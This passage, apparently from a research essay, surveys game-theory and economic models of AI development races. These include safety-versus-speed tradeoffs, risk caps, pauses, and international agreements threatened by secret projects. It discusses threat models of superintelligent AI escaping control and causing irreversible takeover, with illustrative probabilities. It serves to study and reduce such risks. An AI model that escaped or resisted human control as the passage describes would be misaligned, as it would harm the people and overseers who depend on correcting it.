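There may be no date on which safety research is complete, so the deadline model may have nothing to compare with its deadline. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai worries about "illegible" safety problems, which hardly anyone has noticed or can explain to the people in charge. A team that has solved every problem it knows about can still be in danger from one it missed. Dai would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design over years or decades, as happens in the US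 government's public process for choosing encryption standards.

One of Dai's critics replied that his comparison with cryptography proves too much. Amateurs are often wrong about the security of their own systems, but experts can build systems that are probably secure against particular attacks, given certain assumptions. However, users can replace a broken code, while a superintelligent AI that had escaped control might not let anyone replace it.

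The draft treaty has no end date either. It suggests that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Whether these conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, and the United States and China could each veto changes to the rules.

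AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do much of it. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but they would not rely on it. An AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the alignment problem, and people may have no good reason to trust a stronger AI's work.

Even if the research never ends, its speed still matters. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and that each year of research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. After five years the risk is 11.8%, and after ten it is 7%. The risk never reaches zero, but each year of delay reduces it, by two percentage points in the first year and by less than one in the tenth. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how much risk another year would remove, and what would be lost by waiting, than whether T_S comes before T_D.

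### How talk of a race can start one

*International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early essay on the possibility that governments would build AGI first, warned against publicising the idea of an arms race too widely, in case this sped up the race. Grace later used a simple game to ask whether AI is an arms race at all.

In a model of an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. The table gives the average result for one player.

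| | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building carries no risk of destruction, you are better off building regardless of what your rival does, and if destruction is certain, you are always better off holding back. If the risk is 50%, the best choice is to do what your rival does, because building is better if they build (−6 against −10) and holding back is better if they hold back (0 against −1).

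With these payoffs, copying is best whenever the risk is between 45% and 90%. Many experts put the risk of extinction from AI closer to 10%, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But Grace, who says her numbers are made up, counts destruction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If the risk is 10% and destruction is more than eight times as bad as losing, building alone is no longer worthwhile, and copying is best again.

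When each side does best by copying the other, its decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race, even if the rival would have preferred to stop. Grace thinks people are too quick to see a race, because two opposing sides are easier to picture than billions of people with varied interests. "This is a mental shortcut that could really kill us," she writes. She also points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

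In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned whether winning a race to AI would bring lasting dominance. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it did not give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country now has it. Cars and computers also made fortunes without giving any country lasting dominance. Nuclear weapons were different because there is no slightly worse version that destroys only half a city. A country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, which Alexander compared to having slightly less stealthy bombers.

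He allowed two exceptions. One is a sudden intelligence explosion, in which a six-month lead could become overwhelming overnight. He was sceptical of this, and thought the winner would probably lose control of the AI anyway, because a far stronger version would replace each one before anyone could fix it. The other is that someone needs to work out alignment before AI becomes able to destroy humanity. If a careful group knew how, he would want everyone to cooperate in using its solution or, failing that, he would want that group to win.

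That second exception closely resembles the deadline model. Alexander mainly objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology when discussing safety but a decisive contest when discussing China. His argument weakens the case for a race between rivals but does not affect the case for a deadline.

### Hurrying and competing

Dai objects to racing even when the people doing it care about safety. He argues that MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join in, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money. He also rejects the excuse that it may be right to build AGI first if someone else is going to build it anyway. People tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless, so several groups could each use this excuse to justify racing against the rest.

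In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes people who resist spending time on safety because a careless project might overtake them. Being overtaken frightens them, but the thought of killing everyone through their own mistake does not seem quite real to them. He used to talk the same way. MIRI's position today is blunter. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good intentions make no difference when nobody knows how to give an AI good goals.

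Byrnes, replying to Dai, argued that listing the plan's faults is not enough, because its supporters always knew it was bad and thought the alternatives were worse. Even a large international project would probably rely on untested philosophy, overlook hidden problems and give a few people too much power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build the AI first. It is fair to ask for a comparison, but this argument assumes that someone will certainly build superintelligence fairly soon, which supporters of a treaty hope to prevent.

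Some alignment researchers defend the race by distinguishing between hurrying and competing. They want alignment solved as soon as possible, and would be pleased if another group solved it first. They also think this is consistent with supporting a ban in the meantime. The distinction is sound, but a group that starts out hurrying can end up competing. Critics say this happened to OpenAI when its aim changed from making sure that AGI benefits everyone to building that AGI itself. A group that is only hurrying should be willing to share its safety results and let outsiders check them. MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years, which made outside checks difficult, although openness might also have helped careless developers.

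The same researchers argue that governance can only provide more time, and that the lasting solution has to be technical. Grace thinks extra time would help more than this suggests. One extra year adds eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to go into useful work. Relations between governments can improve in a year, and public opinion can change much faster, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic in February 2020. A short delay might therefore lead to support for a longer one.

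It is less clear when to delay AI development. If the world can sustain only a limited delay, it might do better to save it until AI is nearly dangerous, when safety researchers would have more realistic systems to study. Grace mentions this argument and thinks it could go either way. Scher and colleagues reject it because nobody can reliably tell when AI is about to become dangerous. If governments waited too long and someone trained a dangerous system, limiting training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control the computers that could run the system.

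## Game-theory models of rivals who trade safety for speed

In Grace's arms-race game, each side chooses whether to build. In other models, every developer builds and chooses how much safety to give up to finish sooner. These models describe races between rivals rather than a race against a deadline, but they also help show what might happen when cheap compute lets more developers compete or reduces a leader's advantage.

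Most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that no later one matters. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

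A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d, so it has two options:

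- Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s.
- Overtaking is worth just under s − d, the chance that the follower's own AI works.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses

s = d/e

or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more.

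If the lead is 0.1 and the enmity 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader's payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. Both would do much better with complete safety. The leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.9, win the race and get almost 0.9 instead.

Either doubling the lead to 0.2 or halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader takes every precaution.

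### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. They compared three conditions:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en). Cutting safety slightly makes a team a little more likely to win, but adds risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway.
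- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the best team chooses d/e, where d is its lead over the second-best.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of them. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas, with enmity at 0.5.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
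|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, two teams | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 0.5, five teams | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| μ = 4, two teams | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| μ = 4, five teams | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in their model. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers are much less ignorant now that they test their models on the same public benchmarks.

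More teams usually increase the risk. The best team leads by μ/3 on average when there are two teams, but by only μ/6 when there are five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when states reveal their capabilities, they may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. In their model, this openness reduces risk unless the race is very hostile and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

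Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race can be most dangerous when it has exactly two developers. In his model, every developer ends up with a product, looser restrictions make a product more competitive, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions any developer adopts. The benefit of being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. The result holds when winning is worth fairly little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, and only the one who most wants to win determines which levels of recklessness are possible. A newcomer who cares more about winning than anyone else could therefore make the race more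 dangerous, even though extra developers otherwise make it safer.

A year later Polborn co-wrote a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide limited resources between safety and being first to AGI. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they might as well try to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs also race harder when there are more of them, although the race would disappear if every lab published its discoveries at once.

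The more pessimistic models seem closer to a race for a single decisive AI, while Polborn's 2025 model seems closer to a market in which several companies sell AI at the same time. We can't tell from these models which the real contest will be.

### A race with many rounds

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes a safe developer W rounds. A developer that skips safety works v times as fast, so it finishes in W/v rounds. Developers earn a modest income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if there is a tie. A developer that always skips safety has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it, and it then earns nothing for that round.

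Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their rival's last move. They tend to imitate others who are earning more rather than calculate the best strategy.

If W is small, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Let a developer's average payoff per round be 1 when two safe developers race. Two unsafe developers also share the prize, but sooner and with a risk of disaster, so each gets (1 − p)v. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets the whole prize, worth 2(1 − p)v, and the safe one gets nothing.

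Developers as a group therefore do better when all are safe if 1 is greater than (1 − p)v, or

p > 1 − 1/v

But safe behaviour must also do well against unsafe rivals if it is to spread. A developer that meets both kinds equally often gets 1 + 0 from its two races if it is safe and 3(1 − p)v if it is unsafe. Safety comes out ahead only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%, and regulation has a different effect in each of the three regions:

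- When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without being forced, so regulation adds little.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe but drift towards being unsafe, and regulation helps.
- Below 33%, they drift towards being unsafe and earn more that way, so a rule that requires safety does harm.

With a 60% risk, for example, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, while two safe ones get 1 each. But a developer that skips safety against a safe rival gets 1.2, so each still has an incentive to skip it. With more teams, the middle region grows and the top one disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips safety and wins.

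In a long race, the prize adds little to what developers earn each round. In one example from Han and colleagues, a prize of 10,000 is spread over a million rounds, so it is worth only 0.01 per round. Developers share an income of 4 each round, and safety costs 1. Two safe developers therefore earn about 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones that nobody inspects earn about 2 each, before allowing for disasters. Developers as a group would do better unsafe whenever the risk of disaster is below 50%, but safe strategies can still take over in part of that range. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

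Their case against regulation depends on whose losses count. They measure social welfare by what developers earn, and an unsafe developer's disaster costs only that developer. Sharing the damage among everyone in the race did not change their results for short races, but they did not count harm to people outside the race. A company might reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing its earnings to finish sooner, but that does not justify a 30% chance of a catastrophe that kills other people. The finding that regulation can do harm is therefore a poor guide to the largest dangers of AI.

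Han and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The model leaves out the possibility that accidents might lengthen the race by making the public distrust AI, and that AGI might require solving several problems, each with its own race. Later versions of the model add incentives, commitments and reputation.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on 338 people playing in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the preregistered comparison, players facing a 90% risk chose unsafe moves as often as those facing 60%, although the simple theory predicts that they would be much more careful.

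Players reacted more to each other. In a further, unplanned analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80–90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. AI companies have far more at stake and more time to think than these players, but the results suggest that telling developers how dangerous a race is may not be enough to slow them down.

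### The price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens to safety when compute becomes cheaper. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. If X_P is the compute spent on performance and X_S the compute spent on safety, then

performance: P = b × X_P^β

safety: S = a × X_S^α / P^θ

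where a and b are constants. S is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so an S of 4 means a 20% chance of one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It represents a safety tax, the extra cost of making an AI safe compared with building an equally capable one that is not.

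If a developer buys m times as much compute and divides it in the same proportions as before, S changes by a factor of m^(α − θβ). More compute therefore makes the developer safer if θ is less than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is greater. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with a 20% chance of disaster buys four times as much compute. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 15%, but if θ is 2, it rises to 33%.

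Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when identical developers compete and can change how they divide their compute. Raising the price of compute for everyone makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Yudkowsky's claim that cheap computing does harm on balance corresponds to a high θ. Nobody knows the value of θ for very capable AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as the models get larger, but a chatbot that declines harmful requests is very different from a safe superintelligent AI.

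A government could instead subsidise one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes, because rivals can hardly compete and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more careful than its rivals, because they may neglect safety to keep up. The benefit of a large subsidy also depends on developers caring only about winning. If they valued a more powerful AI for its own sake, some would spend the subsidy on making their AI more powerful.

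The researchers checked these claims by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them mathematically. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

The Jensen model's most important limitation for the deadline model is that developers cannot enter or leave the race. It therefore includes the performance effect of cheaper compute but not the access effect, which sets the deadline.

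### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other and change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the limit set by safety research. Beyond that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

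A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows to that pace while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is a larger amount. Let λ be the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once the firms are past the safe point. For simplicity, assume that it stays constant however far past they go. There are then three cases:

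- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, but a safe pace is.

In the middle case, both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about if the other is determined to race. This case resembles the version of Grace's game in which each side does best by copying the other.

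With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are hazards of 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in a year. Raising g to 0.9 lowers the limits to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower risk, mainly because the firms lose less by waiting for the research.

The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But safety research in the model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model leaves out the possibility that a race draws people and compute away from that research.

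Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. If g is 0.5, six months of secrecy gives a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. In the middle case, a safe pace is stable only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten L. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat discourages cheating.

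*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop only once, and permanently. The danger is a step hazard, which ends when both firms stop, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a state hazard, in which a system that is already too powerful remains dangerous during a pause. If the firms in *Racing to Ruin* see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point. If news travels slowly, or each firm doubts that its rival is rational, both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster news can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

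### What cheap compute changes

Cheap compute could make a rival race more dangerous by adding teams or by narrowing the leader's advantage. The second is probably the greater danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume every team is equally likely to be the best, but a newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's budget will usually be far behind. In their model, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on the team in second place, so a newcomer in sixth place has no effect. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state far behind its rival may not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

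With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80% if open-weight models or cheaper training cut the second team's disadvantage from 0.2 to 0.1. But the performance effect of cheaper training also helps the leader, and might preserve or even widen its lead. The models predict how a narrower lead would affect the risk of disaster, but not whether cheap compute will produce one.

Some critics doubt that developers gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium, and lists several simplifications in its model. There are two players, each chooses once, and the race ends as soon as one of them builds superintelligence.

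That last assumption is hard to reconcile with the deadline model, because if the race ends with the first powerful AI, it does not matter who could afford to build one five years later. Han and colleagues count the rounds until somebody wins, but not the time until outsiders can join. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the price of compute can be high or low, but it does not fall from year to year.

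None of these models has a calendar date by which safety research must be finished. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest, because its safety research takes time to catch up with capability. If capability is ahead by D and safety research closes the gap at rate g, two firms that pause must wait for a time D/g. They can wait that long because the model has no third firm approaching the same capability. If an unregulated developer were going to reach it at time T_D, a pause would protect the two firms only until then. The firms might also have less reason to pause, since racing adds less to the danger if a disaster is likely anyway.

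## Economic models of safety research under a time limit

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written four papers that share one model with a time limit. In the model, safety research makes AI less dangerous each month, but development can be delayed only so long because a rival country would catch up. Gan's model has no equivalent of the deadline model's unregulated developer and does not include the price of compute. But the arithmetic would be much the same whoever was catching up, so these papers are the closest thing to a formal deadline model.

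### Where the numbers come from

Most of the inputs come from a single blog post. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to slow its leading AI companies:

- Pause improvements to frontier models for a while, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, which would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research.
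- Let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to do AI research.
- Cap the risk each company may take, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The post illustrates the last option with a hypothetical "takeoff" involving three leading companies. It begins with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk caps reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

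The project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" after about a week's work, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites one forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%.

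The project also estimates the time limit. It puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, but estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The model follows the frontier through the 18 months of takeoff. The stock of compute, K, doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

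dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute in capability research. The factor φ(F) measures how much the current AI speeds up research, and it grows tenfold during the takeoff. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed, because of the square root. Even so, progress accelerates so much that the second half of the rise in capability takes only three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

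λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, regardless of how fast it is gained. Knowledge reduces both, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

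where s is the share of compute in safety research and a is safety productivity relative to the assumed value. When a is 1 and s is 5%, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Moving all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, since half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

Nobody has measured safety productivity in these units. Gan obtained the 8.3% by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with the stock of compute frozen, would achieve the project's reduction from 75% to 40%. The project made no such claim.

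### A 57-fold reduction in 30 months

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. This is 57 times the cap, and reducing it to the cap takes 5.8 halvings. If all compute goes to safety research and a is 1, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

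This gives a minimum for T_S, the time until safety methods are ready:

T_S ≥ 17.2/a months

If the limit is 30 months, the productivity of safety research, a, must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. If it is lower, no pause, schedule or division of compute makes it possible to keep both promises.

The minimum productivity a rises slowly with the size of the required reduction, for the same reason that T_D changes slowly with the cost of a dangerous system. A cap ten times as strict would need only 3.3 more halvings, which would raise the minimum from 0.57 to 0.90. The time limit has a more direct effect. If the rival needed six months to catch up rather than twelve, the takeoff could last only 24 months and the minimum would be 0.72. Governments may be able to extend this limit, as supporters of treaties and chip controls hope.

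### Learning first

The 17.2-month minimum leaves no compute for building the AI, so a real plan needs more time. In Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research needs an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the other seven eighths can stay in safety research.

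The plan meets both guarantees if a is at least 0.69. It is unknown whether any plan works when a is between 0.57 and 0.69. The requirement is higher mainly because step hazard doubles the danger at the last stage, which adds one more halving.

Under the plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if a is 0.69 and 2% if a is 1. At full speed, it is 75% if a is 1. It would be higher still if a were 0.69, because safety research would be less productive, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the improvement.

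Customers, however, get no service for 30 months, a loss Gan values at 13% of what they would otherwise receive over five years. If the regulator knew that a was at least 1, a version that took less from customers could keep the same promises. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then leave customers 39% of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1% over five years, and the risk would be 8%. Good evidence about safety productivity would therefore be valuable even if it did not speed up the research.

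The cap alone gives much weaker protection than these results suggest. A hazard of 0.0492 a month, sustained for 30 months, produces a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk under the plan is low because the hazard stays far below the cap until near the end.

Some of these results hold up under other assumptions. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds for a fall slightly, from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59, although the cost to customers rises from 13% to 43%. The thresholds are the same whether the risk at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5%, but the cap is tightened in proportion each time, to 0.0018 a month in the 5% case, which makes this a weaker test. A regulator who kept the original cap when the risk is lower would need much less safety knowledge.

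The plan depends much more on whether lessons from early AIs apply to later ones. If half the knowledge is lost during the takeoff, the plan needs an a of 1.07, so it fails at the assumed productivity.

### Early or late delay

The AI Futures Project worries that a fixed limit on research compute would slow AI at the wrong time. Most of the extra months would come early, but later months would be more valuable because AIs would be smart enough to help with alignment. In the basic version of Gan's model, early months are worth more because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows, and waiting is fairly safe while the AI is weak. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute moved to safety, cuts the modeled risk from 75% to 15%. Late in the takeoff, a pause can add more danger than it removes, because the AI already in use is dangerous and less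 of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best time to pause is after 9.2 months, but waiting that long reduces the risk only from 30% to 27%.

Some policies depend much more on these assumptions than others. The table shows how many percentage points each of three policies cuts from the 75% risk when it uses the full year of delay. A negative number means the policy increases the risk.

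| | Minimum compute shares | Pause with safety research | Monthly risk cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assumptions | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| Safety research half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 |
| Safety research three times as productive by the end | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 |

The risk cap does badly in three of the four cases because it slows the lab only once the hazard reaches the limit. The lab then spends many months with dangerous AI, and a moderate hazard over a long period can add up to more risk than a high hazard over a short one. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run cap the best of its four options, partly because it would encourage companies to choose safer designs and better monitoring. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cap because the simulated lab can only slow down and move compute into safety research.

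If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum compute shares increase the risk by 5.4 points because they prolong exposure. A 12-month pause at the start still reduces the risk by 4.7 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the lab then passes quickly through the most dangerous stages. This rapid progress is usually why people fear a compute overhang. The pause's benefit depends on the assumption that faster advances are no more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are.

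### How growing compute wears out an agreement

A single country can pause only until its rival catches up, but two countries could pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival whose capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first it provides 81% of the rival's progress, but its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. A rival six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

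Better secrecy could add more time than limits on the rival's hardware. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity extends them only to 13.3.

If both countries stop capability research, the gap between them stays the same. But their compute keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. It would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years, and the leader would have only that long to discover the project and respond.

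Whether the agreement survives depends on what each government has to gain. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. If the chance of catching it in time is q, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q

on average, so q must be at least 32% to make cooperation as attractive. A cheat would still succeed about two times in three, which is enough to deter a government with these payoffs but hardly a guarantee.

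As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need to monitor more closely to keep q at 32%. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from avoiding a race, which is 1.5. At the assumed cost of monitoring, that is enough as long as a secret project would need at least 6.9 months to overtake. After 18.9 months, a secret project would need less time than that, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

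Gan considers two ways to make it last longer:

- The countries could also commit to equal safety research and let each other verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement can last 25.5 months.
- Monitoring could become half as expensive. The agreement then remains worthwhile for at least 31.8 months. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a secret project to overtake before the leader restarts anyway.

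These dates are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them. They barely change if the takeoff lasts 36 months, but the 18.9-month figure falls to 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, or if the leader needs two months to restart. The agreement is never worthwhile if monitoring costs twice as much, or if the rival has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind. The payoffs are invented, and the example treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the leader would still finish the takeoff first.

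They also assume that a race is less dangerous than in the rest of the model, where it carries an 80% risk. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather let its rival go ahead than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable at first. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous and before the time to respond became too short. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the agreement would stop working almost immediately.

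A separate plan from the AI Futures Project has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these limits. Such a pause would probably also have to restrict the growth of compute, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

The benefits of a joint pause also depend on what happens after the first country finishes. If its AI somehow makes the second country's AI safe, a 24-month pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe. If the second country carries on and takes its own risks, the risk of catastrophe is 79%. In the deadline model, there could be many such latecomers.

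### Racing companies and the cost of safety

A rule that binds only one country's companies could still slow them considerably. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that three competing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen that to 69 months. The rule would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06% and reduce the risk from 75% to 6%.

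The difference comes from how much each month of delay must reduce the total hazard, H, to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, another month must lower H by at least 0.0025, the cost of receiving profits a month later. A competing lab requires a reduction of 0.083. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which triples the 0.0025 to 0.0075, and the remaining 0.075 reflects the risk of losing a commercial prize to a faster rival.

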